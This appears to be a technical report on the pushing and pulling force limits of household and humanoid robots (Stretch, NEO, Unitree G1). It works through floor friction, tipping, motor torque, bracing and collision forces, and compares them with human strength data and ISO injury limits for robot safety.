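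The coefficient of friction, μ, is mostly between 0.5 and 0.95 on a dry household floor and between 0.15 and 0.6 on a wet or greasy one. In Kim's pilot tests, about 10 millilitres of water per square metre, a film a hundredth of a millimetre thick, was enough to reduce friction by 30%. One tile in the tests by Sudoł and colleagues had the best grip of all when dry, 0.95 with rubber, and the worst when wet, 0.15. Mopping that tile would lower the 60 kg robot's slip limit from 559 N to 88 N.

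Other measurements of wooden floors are difficult to use here. Miklečić and Jirouš-Rajković (2021), in *The Relationship between Roughness of Finished Wood Floors and Slip Resistance*, tested oiled and polyurethane-coated beech and oak with a pendulum, a standard way of grading floors for pedestrians. The test swings a rubber-faced weight across the floor and measures how much energy it loses. The National Bureau of Standards, in *An Overview of Floor Slip-Resistance Research* (1976), warned that the contact pressure varies erratically during the swing, which makes the lost energy hard to convert into a friction coefficient.

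Multiplying μ by weight assumes that friction grows in proportion to the load. According to the National Bureau of Standards, this holds to within about 10% in most cases, and the size of the contact area makes no difference. The exceptions are pairs of surfaces that both deform easily, so a soft rubber foot on a carpet or a foam play mat may not follow the rule. A resting foot also tends to grip better the longer it stands, as the surfaces stick together. Several investigators have observed that water can improve the grip of a leather sole, possibly because of the same sticking.

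Robot soles need their own friction measurements. In *Material Recognition CNNs and Hierarchical Planning for Biped Robot Locomotion* (2017), researchers loaded the foot of a two-legged robot with 1.5 kg and pulled it with a force gauge, five times on each surface and on at least three surfaces of each material. The robot then used its camera to recognise the material ahead and looked up the expected friction. *Walking on Roofs* (2026) describes a similar test on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with hollow rubber feet. The researchers pressed a foot onto a roof tile with 60 N and dragged it 10 cm. They could not reliably measure the force at which the foot began to slip, because the rubber gradually deformed first, so they measured sliding friction instead.

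Because grip varies from floor to floor, a safety engineer has to ensure that a robot doesn't push too hard on the grippiest floor in the house, where its slip limit is highest, and that it doesn't fall on the wettest. The usual way to prevent falls is to fit a grippier sole, which raises the slip limit. Makers of household humanoids therefore have a good reason to weaken the protection that poor traction provides.

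### Wheels and the load they carry

A wheeled robot pushes by turning its wheels against the floor. A wheel without a motor rolls freely and contributes nothing, so the slip limit depends only on the load carried by the driven wheels:

slip limit on wheels = μ × load on the driven wheels

Stretch, a 23 kg household robot, has two driven wheels at the front and one passive wheel at the back. Kemp and colleagues balanced it on a metal cylinder and found that its centre of mass lies 16 cm ahead of the rear wheel. The driven wheels are 24 cm ahead of the rear wheel, so they carry two thirds of the weight, or about 150 N of 226 N. On a floor with μ = 0.6, they slip at 90 N, compared with 135 N if they carried the whole weight.

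Pushing also shifts load between the wheels. If Stretch drives forwards into an obstacle at table height, the obstacle pushes it backwards and presses its rear wheel into the floor. The driven front wheels lose the same amount of load, which reduces their grip. This load equals the push times its height, divided by the 24 cm between the front and rear wheels. At a height of one metre, every newton of push takes more than four newtons off the driven wheels. They begin to spin at 26 N, well below the 90 N expected from the load at rest. Driving backwards adds load to the driven wheels, but the robot then tips forwards over them at 18 N.

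### Balance, and why Stretch is light

For a humanoid, the distance in the tipping formula is measured from the heels to the centre of mass. Stretch's three wheels form a triangle on the floor, and when its arm pushes out to the side, the robot tips over a slanting edge of that triangle.

Kemp and colleagues calculated how this changes the distance in the formula. Let α be the angle between the slanting edge and the robot's fore-and-aft line. The centre of mass is 16 cm × sin α from the edge, and only the push times cos α turns the robot over it. Dividing the distance by cos α gives an effective distance of 16 cm × tan α. Since tan α is the triangle's half-width (15.75 cm) divided by its length (24 cm), the effective distance is 10.5 cm. Multiplying this by the weight of 226 N gives the 23.68 N·m that they divide by the height of the arm.

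They checked the result by hooking a force gauge to the robot near its fingertips and pulling until it began to tip. They repeated each pull five times, with the arm both retracted and extended, and the readings in each set varied by less than 1 N. Extending the arm moves the centre of mass sideways, so the robot can push harder but cannot pull as hard.

The next table gives the push at which Stretch first slips or tips on a floor with μ = 0.6. The figures come from its measured dimensions and assume that its motors are strong enough and the push doesn't twist it round.

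| Height of the push | Driving forwards | Pushing sideways with the arm | Driving backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 56 N, slips | 90 N, slips | 72 N, tips |
| 0.5 m | 40 N, slips | 47 N, tips | 36 N, tips |
| 1.0 m | 26 N, slips | 24 N, tips | 18 N, tips |

Whatever its weight, a robot slips before it tips if μ is less than the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the tipping edge, divided by the height of the push. For Stretch, only the two thirds of its weight on the driven wheels provides traction, so with its arm out to the side at a height of one metre, it slips first only if μ is below about 0.16. The most slippery of the soapy tiles is just below that value.

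Stretch also shows that a robot's motors can exert much more force than it takes to tip the robot over. Kemp and colleagues fixed the force gauge to the ground, switched off the robot's force limits and had it pull with more than 70 N. They stopped there to avoid damaging it, so the arm may be stronger still. According to the tipping formula, Stretch can exert 70 N without tipping only when its arm is lower than about 34 cm. At table height, it would tip before reaching 70 N.

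The same thing can happen to a humanoid. In an experiment described in *Balance of Humanoid robot in Multi-contact and Sliding Scenarios* (2019), the research humanoid HRP-4 had to press its hand against a surface with 60 N. It failed before reaching 20 N when its centre of mass was held in a fixed position, but reached 60 N when the controller let it lean into the push.

Kemp and colleagues kept Stretch light because, they argue, a heavier robot does more harm when it collides with something or falls, and is harder to transport and to move out of the way. At 23 kg, Stretch is too heavy for one person to lift under the US safety guidelines they cite, but two people can lift it and one can roll it around. Comparable research robots in their list weigh from 37 kg (Toyota's HSR) to 220 kg (the PR2). Stretch has less spare force than these machines, but many household tasks need little. Many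 drawers and cabinet doors open with less than 20 N, and wiping a person's face takes less than 10 N. In tests in real homes, Stretch opened drawers, vacuumed a couch and moved laundry from a dryer to a basket.

The drawback of relying on balance is that a robot falls over when it exceeds its tipping limit. It falls away from the object if it was pushing, but if it was pulling on a stuck drawer, it falls towards the drawer and anyone standing there.

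### Slip limits of household robots

Few makers publish how hard their robots can push, but a robot's mass is enough to calculate its slip limit. The table uses the 30 kg that 1X lists for NEO and the 57 kg that Tesla announced in 2021 for its planned humanoid, which may differ from the current machine. For comparison, it also includes the 70 kg research humanoid from the whole-body compliance experiments and Stretch, counting only the load on Stretch's driven wheels. All figures are for level pushes on an open floor.

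| Robot | Soapy polished tile, μ = 0.15 | μ = 0.3 | Typical dry floor, μ = 0.6 | Grippiest dry tile, μ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch, 23 kg | 23 N | 45 N | 90 N | 143 N |
| NEO, 30 kg | 44 N | 88 N | 177 N | 280 N |
| Tesla's 2021 design, 57 kg | 84 N | 168 N | 335 N | 531 N |
| Research humanoid, 70 kg | 103 N | 206 N | 412 N | 652 N |

For the three humanoids, the μ = 0.3 column also gives the force at which a robot would tip if its hands were one metre above the floor and its centre of mass were 0.3 m ahead of its heels. In that posture, NEO would tip at 88 N on any floor where it didn't slip first, which is below ISO's sustained limits for the chest and abdomen. Its slip limit on a typical dry floor is 177 N, which is above both. Low weight therefore keeps even NEO, the lightest of the three, within the limits only if it also stands fairly upright.

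By human standards, 177 N is a modest push. *Pushing and Pulling*, a guide from Canada's occupational safety centre (CCOHS), lists 225 N as the most that a standing worker should exert with the whole body, and 110 N with the arms fully extended. When a person and a robot push against each other on a level floor, the forces on them are equal, so the one with less grip slides first. Kroemer and Robinson's men averaged 300 N on linoleum, and the researchers estimated that all but the weakest 5% could manage 200 N. Most men could therefore hold their ground against a 30 kg robot on such a floor, however strong its motors were. This is a better reason to believe that a person could overpower a household robot than any promise about its motors. But a 20 kg child would slide at about 118 N, and a person with their back to a wall cannot slide away.

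Anything a robot carries also adds to its weight. If NEO carried 20 kg of shopping, its slip limit on a typical dry floor would rise from 177 N to 294 N, and it could apply that force with its hip or shoulder while its hands were full. Holding the shopping in front would move the combined centre of mass forwards and raise the tipping limit too. 1X says NEO can lift about 70 kg, more than twice its own weight, so a limit calculated for the unloaded robot could be far too low.

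### Forces that do not depend on traction

Some forces need no sideways reaction from the floor. A robot that squeezes an arm between its two hands pushes them against each other, so the force depends only on its joints. A robot that presses down on someone lying on the floor can put its whole weight on them, which is 294 N for a 30 kg machine, however slippery the floor is. The calculated slip limits also do not apply to a robot that braces itself against a wall, has feet that stick to the floor, or pushes together with other robots.

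A moving robot can also exert a large force without any help from the floor. Its momentum is its mass times its speed, and to stop it something has to push back for long enough to take that momentum away:

average force = mass × change in speed ÷ time taken

A 60 kg robot that walks into someone at 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, and stops in a tenth of a second exerts an average force of 600 N, far above its slip limit of 353 N on a typical dry floor. The peak force would be higher still. The average would be the same on ice. This assumes the robot's whole body stops together, as it might if its arms were locked straight and the person had their back to a wall. If its arms or waist gave way, the robot would take longer to stop and exert less force. If the person weighed 75 kg and could move freely, the two would move off together at 0.44 m/s, and the average force over the same tenth of a second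 would be about 330 N.

The result is similar for energy. At 1 m/s the robot carries 30 joules of kinetic energy, about 19 times the 1.6 joules that ISO's model permits a chest to absorb in a brief blow. Bending joints and the person's own movement would absorb much of that, but they would have to absorb nearly all of it to keep the chest within the limit.

A slippery floor makes this kind of collision more likely. A robot that detects a person in its way has to brake, and traction limits its braking force just as it limits its push. From 1 m/s, it needs at least 8.5 cm to stop without skidding on a floor with μ = 0.6, but 34 cm on soapy tile with μ = 0.15. Mass doesn't change these distances, because a heavier robot has more momentum but also more grip. If it fails to stop, though, a lighter robot strikes with less force. At the same speed and over the same tenth of a second, a 30 kg robot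 would average 300 N, which is half the force of the 60 kg robot but still more than twice what ISO permits on the chest in a sustained push.

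## Which limit real robots reach first

The 60 kg robot in the earlier example tips at 177 N when it pushes with its hands a metre above the floor, although its feet would not slip until the force reached 353 N on a floor with μ = 0.6. It can use only half its grip because its centre of mass is just 0.3 m ahead of its heels. Posture therefore strongly affects which limit a robot reaches first, and the most useful measurements come from robots that researchers have trained to lean.

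### How far a robot has to lean

For a push on level ground, the balance of torques that Zhuang and colleagues use can be written as:

push × hand height = weight × horizontal distance from centre of pressure to centre of mass

To use all of its grip, the robot has to push with μ times its weight. Putting this into the balance cancels the weight:

distance needed = μ × hand height

With its hands at 1.0 m on a floor with μ = 0.6, the robot needs a horizontal distance of 0.6 m between its centre of mass and its centre of pressure, twice the distance in the earlier example. If the straight line between those two points is 0.9 m long, it has to tilt 42 degrees from the vertical. Lowering the hands to 0.7 m reduces the horizontal distance to 0.42 m and the tilt to 28 degrees.

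A walking robot can also gain this distance by moving its feet. The planner that guides training in *HULK* uses the same balance to place the foot further out at each step, in proportion to the force on the body and its height.

Zhuang and colleagues work out the balance for a ramp, where the robot has to hold the box up as well as overcome friction:

push needed = box weight × (sin α + μ × cos α)

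Here α is the slope of the ramp and μ is the friction coefficient under the box. A physics simulator adapted a single pushing motion on level ground to 176 combinations of box mass and slope. During training, the controller received only the original motion but was rewarded for matching the adapted one, so it had to adjust to how the box and the robot responded to the push.

In simulation, this controller delivered the box in 89% of attempts, compared with 58% for a controller trained to keep the original posture. The estimated push at which a controller failed half the time was 92 N with the adapted postures and 66 N with the original one, although the robot's motors and the floor were the same. An attempt also counted as a failure if the box ended up more than 10 cm from its target, so these forces are not strictly tipping limits.

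The researchers did not measure how hard the real Unitree G1 pushed, but the ramp formula gives an estimate. If the friction coefficient under the box was 0.5, as in the simulation, the 19 kg box on the 10-degree treadmill needed a push of about 124 N. That is 36% of the robot's weight, taking its mass as 35 kg. The feet needed another 60 N of grip to keep the robot itself from sliding down the slope. The belt must then have had a friction coefficient of at least 0.54 under the feet. Over nine runs, the G1 pushed for eight and a half minutes without falling, so these tests did not find its limit.

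Leaning also reduced the effort required of the arms. A motor's heat output grows roughly with the square of its torque, so Zhuang and colleagues used heat to compare the effort of the two controllers in simulation. For the same push over the same distance, the leaning robot's arms produced 22% less heat because its torso supplied more of the push. A robot that leans well can therefore push harder before it tips and needs less arm torque to do so, which makes a cap on arm torque less effective.

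### Earlier pushing robots

Engineers chose pushing postures well before they trained controllers this way. In *Controlling and Maximizing Humanoid Robot Pushing Force through Posture*, Jun, Alspach and Oh (2012) modelled a humanoid as two linked pendulums to calculate the force at which it would lose its balance. They raised that force by setting the robot's feet apart and changing its posture, and compared the results with an experiment.

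*Robots Learn to Push Heavy Objects With Their Bodies, Just Like You* (Ackerman, 2015) describes how researchers at the University of Tokyo gave the humanoid HRP-2 a set of postures, each able to push harder than the last. The robot worked through them until the object moved. It used the tilt of its body to estimate how far the object had moved, and lengthened or shortened its steps to match.

Later researchers reported the mass of the box, which is harder to interpret because the force needed to push it also depends on friction. Li and Nguyen (2023), in *Kinodynamics-based Pose Optimization for Humanoid Loco-manipulation*, simulated a 17 kg humanoid that pushed a 20 kg box, or 118% of its own mass. If the friction coefficient under the box was 0.5, the push was 98 N, or 59% of the robot's weight. In a level push, the friction coefficient under the robot's feet would have to be at least 1.18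 times the coefficient under the box. The arm motors had plenty of torque for this. Each could produce 33.5 N·m, which is enough to push with a force equal to the robot's weight if the line of the push passes 0.2 m from the joint.

In *Dynamic Mobile Manipulation via Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation of a Wheeled Humanoid*, Purushottam, Jung and colleagues (2023) tested SATYRR, a real robot that balances on two wheels. When a human operator in a motion-capture frame leaned forward, SATYRR leaned too, and it pushed boxes weighing up to 105% of its own weight at 0.2 m/s. Such a robot has no soles along which to shift the load, so its centre of pressure is always where its wheels touch the floor. In a steady push, its lean therefore sets the force exactly.

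The researchers deliberately left SATYRR's wheel speed and position out of its balance controller. If the controller had been steering the robot toward a set position while a heavy box held it back, it would have driven the wheels harder and harder until they slipped.

### How hard the Unitree G1 can pull

The best force measurements for a humanoid come from pulling tests on the G1. In *FALCON*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a controller in simulation by applying gradually larger forces to the robot's hands, then used it on the G1 and the Booster T1, another small humanoid. With a handheld force gauge, they measured up to 100 N for pulling a loaded cart, which they put at about 30% of body weight, and up to 40 N for opening a door.

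*Thor* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) built on that work and added a reward for leaning. The reward is highest when the robot's centre of mass is where it must be for the torques to balance. In simulation, the robot stood nearly upright under a light load, but under a heavy one it leaned so far that its centre of mass was no longer above its feet.

They tested the controller on a 35 kg G1 that pulled on a horizontal rope at hand height. In each of 20 trials per condition, they recorded the highest force during ten seconds of steady pulling, excluding jerks. The table compares the average of these peaks with results from their tests of Zhang and colleagues' controller on the G1.

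| How the G1 pulled | Li and colleagues' controller | Share of weight | Zhang and colleagues' controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking backwards, both hands | 168 N | 49% | 99 N |
| Walking backwards, one hand | 148 N | 43% | 92 N |
| Walking forwards, both hands | 146 N | 42% | 83 N |
| Walking forwards, one hand | 78 N | 23% | 78 N |
| Standing, diagonally backwards, both hands | 127 N | 37% | 98 N |
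| Standing, straight backwards, both hands | 60 N | 17% | 53 N |
| Standing, straight forwards, both hands | 35 N | 10% | 27 N |

The rows for pulling forwards are the most relevant to pushing, because when the robot walks forwards with the rope behind it, the rope pulls its hands backwards, just as a pushed object would push them. The demands on balance and grip are therefore the same as in a push, although the load on the arms is different. By this measure, the G1 could push with about 42% of its weight. The men in Kroemer and Robinson's study averaged about 40% of theirs on linoleum and 61% on a rubber mat, though their scores were one-second averages rather than peaks.

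Li and colleagues tested five controllers. Walking backwards with both hands on the rope, the G1 pulled with between 55 N and 168 N depending on the controller, although its motors and weight stayed the same. Removing the leaning reward from the researchers' own controller reduced its pull from 168 N to 105 N. The weaker controllers therefore pulled with much less force than the motors could produce in a better posture and, assuming that all the tests took place on the same floor, less than the floor's grip allowed. They were limited by how well they balanced the robot.

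Tests on a fire door that took about 60 N to open with one hand give more direct evidence of this. The G1 opened the door in 85% of attempts with Li and colleagues' controller, and in 60%, 15% and 0% with three others. The researchers report that the others failed mainly because pulling with one hand made the robot unstable.

It is less clear what limited the best controller to 168 N, because Li and colleagues don't report a cause or the friction of the floor. A level pull of 49% of the robot's weight needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.49, which is close to the lowest values for dry household floors. On a floor with μ = 0.6, the G1's slip limit would be 206 N, and 168 N is about four fifths of that. The robot's feet may have been about to slip, or its motors or balance may have set the limit.

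### Standing still and pulling with one hand

The standing results are much lower, and tipping probably explains most of the difference. If the G1's hands were 0.8 m above the floor and its body stayed upright, a forward pull of 35 N would move its centre of pressure 8 cm towards its heels, and a backward pull of 60 N would move it 14 cm towards its toes. The total of 22 cm is a plausible foot length for a robot 1.32 m tall. The G1 pulled harder diagonally, perhaps because the area under its feet extends furthest towards the corners. But this accounts for only about 85 N of the 127 N it managed diagonally backwards, so it probably leaned as well.

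In a similar test, Zhang and colleagues pulled on the standing G1 and T1 and recorded the largest force each robot could resist without losing its balance, so balance was certainly the limit. They attribute the difference between the robots mainly to the height of the centre of mass. But the only height that matters in the tipping formula for a steady pull is that of the hands, so the more stable robot may simply have had lower hands.

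When pulling forwards with one hand, the two controllers in the table both reached about 78 N, although one was 75% stronger than the other with both hands. Removing the leaning reward lowered the one-handed pull only from 78 N to 70 N, which suggests that something other than leaning was limiting the robot, most likely the strength of the arm. Twisting is a less likely cause, because a one-handed pull also twists the robot when it walks backwards, and there the G1 managed 148 N. Li and colleagues give no cause for this either.

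### When the motors give out first

Zhang and colleagues had to allow for weak arms before applying a force to the simulated hand. For each arm joint, they calculated how much torque was left after holding up the arm and divided it by the distance from the joint to the line of the force. They took the smallest result as the largest force the arm could bear. This is the joint limit from the earlier formula, applied to every joint in the arm.

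They also tried training without this check, using random forces of up to 100 N in each horizontal direction and 100 N downwards. The forces so often exceeded what the joints could supply that training stalled at 60% of the intended force. The resulting controller also held the arms much less accurately. So although the G1 can pull a cart with 100 N, in many arm positions its joints could not hold that much force.

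Heat also limits the joints, depending on how long the robot has to keep up the effort. On the real robots, the motors quickly overheated when they had to sustain high torques, especially at the wrists. Zhang and colleagues could not get a robot to carry much more than 2 kg in each hand with its arms in their normal position. In a simulation that limited torque but ignored heat, the robot carried more than 3 kg in each hand with the same controller.

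A 2 kg load pulls down on the hand with 20 N, whereas pulling a cart with 100 N puts about 50 N on each hand. The researchers say the motors handled the cart better because it needed only brief bursts of high torque. The direction of the force probably helped too, since a pull along an outstretched arm takes little torque.

Overheating limits useful work, but it would do little to protect a person. A motor that can hold 20 N for several minutes can exert much more for a few seconds, which is long enough to hurt someone.

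### Why towing a car takes little force

Videos of robots towing vehicles make the robots look much stronger than they are. On level ground, the robot only has to overcome the vehicle's rolling resistance, which comes mostly from the tyres flattening and recovering, and from friction in the bearings. Dragging a box takes much more force for its weight, often half that weight or more, because the robot has to overcome friction across the box's whole base.

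Li and colleagues' G1 towed a 1.7-tonne car, nearly fifty times its own weight, more than five metres in 80% of attempts. The car was in neutral with two adults inside. The robot pulled with about 160 N, or 1% of the car's weight. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the same force could drag a box of at most about 33 kg, slightly less than the robot's own weight.

The mass of a rolling load is a poor guide to the force needed to move it, because wheels and floors vary so much. In another demonstration, the G1 needed about 130 N to pull a rack carrying a 70 kg load, four fifths of the force it needed for the car. Slope matters even more. A gradient of 1 in 100, which most people wouldn't notice, adds or removes about 167 N for a car of this mass. The robot would need twice the force uphill, and the car would almost roll by itself downhill.

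A robot could likewise tow a three-tonne aircraft with about 290 N if the aircraft rolled as easily as the car. Towing can still be a fair test of traction if someone measures the force. The 160 N pull required grip equal to 47% of the G1's weight, almost as much as its best pull on the rope.

Cart tests without a force gauge are hard to compare for the same reason. *HULK* reports the heaviest cart that the G1 could pull while walking backwards with each of four controllers. It was 300 kg with the paper's own controller, 200 kg with Zhang and colleagues', 130 kg with Li and colleagues' and 75 kg with a fourth. If the 300 kg load rolled as easily as the car, pulling it took only about 30 N. On small castors it could have taken several times that.

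These results also reverse the ranking from Li and colleagues' tests, where Li and colleagues' controller pulled 69% harder than Zhang and colleagues'. Each team's controller came first in its own tests, perhaps because each team knew best how to set up its own software. The ranking is therefore unreliable, but both sets of tests support the finding that changing the software can triple or quadruple what the same robot can pull.

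Other cart tests took little force and were well within the robot's abilities. *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes a G1 that pushed a cart with a commanded force of up to 40 N and pulled it with 35 N while leaning back. These forces are 10 to 12% of the robot's weight.

### Why few robots are reported to slip

Only one of these experiments clearly ended because a robot lost its grip. *Bounded haptic teleoperation of a quadruped robot's foot posture* (2019) describes a four-legged robot that pushed against scaffolding while an operator controlled the force. The researchers calculated the largest forces the robot could exert in its posture, then had the operator deliberately exceed them. In one mostly vertical direction, the calculated maximum was 30.68 N. The force just passed it, at 30.69 N, and a hind leg slipped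 about a second and a half later. The close agreement is partly luck, since the researchers mention errors in both the model and the force estimate.

In *Adaptive CLF-MPC With Application To Quadrupedal Robots* (2021), a four-legged robot dragged boxes of about 16 and 21 kg. The heavier box caused strong oscillations that made the robot unstable, so the problem was again balance. Dragging that box would take a little over 100 N if the friction coefficient were 0.5.

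Slipping may be rare in these reports because laboratory floors tend to have good grip. Zhang and colleagues trained their controller on simulated floors with friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.25, which covers most dry household floors but almost no wet ones. The G1 would slip at 103 N on a floor with μ = 0.3, well below the 146 N it managed walking forwards, and at 52 N on the soapiest tile, with μ = 0.15. Li and colleagues say they have not yet systematically tested their controller on floors with different friction, or studied how the motors heat up over long periods.

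### Where each view holds

The next table lists the limits found for each robot. It leaves out the limit set by floor friction because that friction is mostly unknown for these robots.

| Test | Force | Share of weight | What failed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, G1 (35 kg) walking | up to 168 N | 49% | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues, G1 standing | 35–127 N | 10–37% | Not reported, probably balance |
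| Zhang and colleagues, G1 and T1 pulling carts | up to 100 N | about 30% | No failure reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, G1 and T1 standing | measured at loss of balance | – | Balance |
| Zhang and colleagues, G1 carrying weights | about 20 N down on each hand | – | Heat in the wrists |
| Zhuang and colleagues, G1 pushing a 19 kg box uphill | about 124 N, calculated | 36% | No failure |
| *HULK*, G1 pulling a 300 kg cart | not measured | – | Falls, torque stops and drops counted together |
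| *Bounded haptic teleoperation of a quadruped robot's foot posture*, four-legged robot | about 31 N | – | Grip |

Weight and traction limit how hard a humanoid can push or pull when it stands upright with its feet side by side. The G1 begins to tip when it pulls straight forwards or backwards with a force between a tenth and a fifth of its weight. Its motors can produce much more force than that, so a cap on their torque would matter only if it were very low.

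When a robot works with one hand, holds a load out in front or keeps up an effort for minutes, its arm or wrist motors can give out while its feet are still secure. These situations are common in housework, so a cap on arm torque would affect many ordinary tasks, but it would have less effect on a push with the whole body.

A robot that leans and walks can push much harder than one that stays fairly upright, though weight still matters most. If a 30 kg robot could push with 42% of its weight, as the G1 did when walking forwards, it would reach about 125 N, compared with the 88 N at which it tips when fairly upright. At 125 N it would be close to slipping on the less grippy dry floors and would already have slipped on a wet one.

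New software can change how far a robot leans, and so the force at which it tips. This weakens one argument for relying on weight, which is that an intruder can't change a robot's mass or the floor. A tipping limit that a manufacturer measures with today's controller could be too low after the next update. The slip limit for a level push is more dependable because it doesn't depend on how well the robot balances.

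## How much bracing adds

A robot can exceed the slip limit for a level push on an open floor by aiming its push upwards or by bracing a foot, a hip or its back against something that doesn't move.

### Pushing partly upwards

Suppose the robot pushes at an angle β above the horizontal. The object pushes back along the same line, backwards and down, so each newton of horizontal push adds tan β newtons to the load on the feet. The limit becomes:

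slip limit at angle β = μ × weight ÷ (1 − μ × tan β)

These are the results for the 60 kg robot on a floor with μ = 0.6:

| Angle of the push | Horizontal push at which the feet slip | Load on the feet |
|---|---|---|
| 20° downwards | 290 N | 483 N |
| Level | 353 N | 589 N |
| 20° upwards | 452 N | 753 N |
| 40° upwards | 711 N | 1,186 N |
| 50° upwards | 1,239 N | 2,066 N |

At about 59 degrees, μ × tan β reaches 1 and the slip limit becomes infinite. The robot is then wedged, because pushing harder also presses its feet down hard enough to keep them from slipping. A chair jammed under a door handle holds the door shut in the same way.

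On a smooth vertical surface, palm friction limits how steeply the robot can push. If μ is 0.6 at the palms, the steepest angle is 31 degrees, which gives the 552 N limit found earlier for a robot that heaves as it pushes. The robot can wedge itself against such a surface only if the friction coefficients at its palms and soles multiply to at least 1, and few pairs of dry household surfaces grip that well. A handle or the underside of a shelf removes this restriction because it catches the hands.

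People also push upwards without being told to. The men in Kroemer and Robinson's tests did so in every condition. The panel made this easy because its rough linen cover had a friction coefficient above 1, so the men's bodies "virtually interlocked" with it. On the steel floor, a man of average weight pushing upwards at 45 degrees could have reached 325 N before slipping. The men averaged 210 N, so they used only part of the grip that pushing upwards could have given them.

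An upward push also raises the tipping limit, but often not enough for a robot to use the extra grip. If the 60 kg robot stands fairly upright with its hands 1.0 m high and 0.7 m ahead of its heels, aiming the push 20 degrees upwards raises its tipping limit from 177 N to 237 N. It would still have to lean to reach the 452 N that its grip allows.

### Why the height of the support matters

A step behind the heels stops the feet from sliding, so the slip limit disappears. The tipping limit stays almost the same, because the step pushes on the robot at floor height, just as friction did. A support higher up also resists the backward turn. If it supplies the whole horizontal reaction, the tipping limit becomes:

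tipping limit with a support = weight × (distance of the centre of mass ahead of the heels) ÷ (height of the hands − height of the support)

The table applies this to the 60 kg robot on a floor with μ = 0.3, with its hands at 1.0 m and its centre of mass 0.3 m ahead of its heels.

| What the robot has behind it | Slip limit | Tipping limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 177 N | 177 N |
| A low step at its heels | None | 177 N |
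| The edge of a worktop, 0.8 m high | None | 883 N |
| A wall that meets its back at hand height | None | None |

Braced against a low step, the robot must still lean to push harder, but it can lean as far as its joints allow without its feet sliding. With its centre of mass 0.6 m ahead of its heels, it could push with 353 N, even on a wet floor. A wall at hand height removes both limits even if the robot stands upright, because the push and the reaction lie on the same line.

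### How hard braced people push

Kroemer and Robinson's braced trials show how much difference this makes. In three of them, a wooden footrest 6 cm high supported the men's feet, and in a fourth the men put their feet flat against a wall. The experimenters set the distances and the panel height in proportion to each man's body, using the positions that had worked best in an earlier study by Kroemer.

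They also compared their results with those of Fox, who had 52 of his young men brace their shoes against the rungs of a ladder fixed to the floor. The table gives the average pushes and also shows the footrest results as a share of the men's average body weight.

| Direction | Steel floor | Rubber mat | Footrest | Share of body weight, footrest | Fox's ladder rungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, both hands | 210 N | 460 N | 530 N | 70% | 950 N |
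| Sideways, shoulder | 200 N | 460 N | 810 N | 107% | 1,000 N |
| Backwards | 190 N | 590 N | 1,380 N | 182% | 1,210 N |

With their feet against the wall, the men pushed backwards with an average force of 2,360 N, more than three times their body weight and twelve times their push on steel.

Posture made little difference on steel, but with a footrest the backward push was 2.6 times as strong as the forward one. Kroemer and Robinson attribute this difference to the path the force takes through the body. In a forward push it passes through bent arms, which they call weak links. A sideways push with the shoulder bypasses the arms, and a backward push also uses the strong muscles that straighten the legs.

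Posture probably also explains why Fox's men pushed forwards so much harder. They could choose their own, whereas Kroemer and Robinson required their men to stand on one foot or keep both feet the same distance from the panel. In Kroemer's earlier study, men using a footrest averaged 690 N. Bent arms therefore limit how hard a person can push, but that limit depends on how the rest of the body supports them.

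A badly placed support can also help little. With the footrest, the average forward push was only 15% higher than on the rubber mat, where the men chose their own footing. Pushes also varied much more with the footrest, so the estimated push of the weakest 5% was lower than on the mat.

The men also used the footrest to wedge themselves in. For the backward push, the centre of the panel was about 58 cm above the floor, and the footrest was about 82 cm from the panel. Even if a man's centre of mass had been at the panel, his weight could not have balanced a push of 1,380 N at that height. He must also have pushed upwards on the panel, with at least 100 N if his push acted at its centre. With the feet on the wall, the push tended to turn the body less, because the force ran almost horizontally from the wall through the legs and torso to the panel.

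*Torque based balancing and multi-contact interaction*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), compares balancing a robot to grasping an object, which helps explain this position. Fingers hold a cup by squeezing it from opposite sides, and the squeeze creates the friction that carries the cup's weight. A man between a panel and a wall creates the squeeze with his legs. When he pushes with 2,360 N, friction could carry an average man's full weight if the coefficients at his back and soles averaged only 0.16. His weight and the floor then barely affect how hard he can push.

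Heavier men still pushed harder with their feet on the wall. The correlation between push force and body weight was 0.57, almost as high as the 0.62 for backward pushes on steel. Kroemer and Robinson cite a study by Laubach that found correlations of up to 0.52 between weight and muscle strength. The heavier men therefore probably pushed harder because they were stronger, but a heavier robot doesn't necessarily have stronger motors.

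For planning work, Kroemer and Robinson estimate that a man can push with 200 N on a floor of medium grip. If he braces his feet securely or has a suitable wall behind him, they raise the estimate to 500 N with both hands or a shoulder, and to 750 N with his back. They suggest only 250 N for a one-handed push with a wall behind him.

### Bracing with a hand or a thigh

At home, people more often steady themselves with the free hand or lean a thigh against a counter. This usually adds less force, closer to a 50% increase than to the multiples above. In *An Investigation of External Support Choices and Behaviours During One Handed Exertions*, Liebregts (2014) had 18 women push, pull and lift as hard as they could with one hand, with or without a support of their choice.

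Leaning and bracing steadied the women against falling and supplied a force to oppose the one at the working hand. They also let the women move closer to the line of the force, which reduced the torque on their upper-body joints. Bracing can therefore raise the joint limit as well as the slip and tipping limits, without stronger muscles or motors.

Not all of the force on a support helps the push. Jones measured the forces that 22 men and women exerted while bracing with a thigh, the free hand or both, and separated the part of the bracing force that opposed the force at the working hand from the rest. The results fell into five patterns. A robot designer therefore can't assume that pressing on a worktop with 100 N adds 100 N to the push.

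People can also change speed by pushing off a wall. In *Human-Informed Robot Agility*, Bauer and Pollard asked 11 people to walk or jog up to a wall and push off with one hand in a new direction. The average peak force ranged from 141 to 273 N, depending on the speed and angles, and the highest single peak was 481 N. These pushes were too brief to compare with the sustained ones above, but they delivered enough momentum to change a 60 kg robot's speed by 0.5 to 1.1 m/s. A robot could therefore gain walking speed by pushing off a wall, even on a floor too slippery for its feet to help much.

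### How a robot chooses what to brace against

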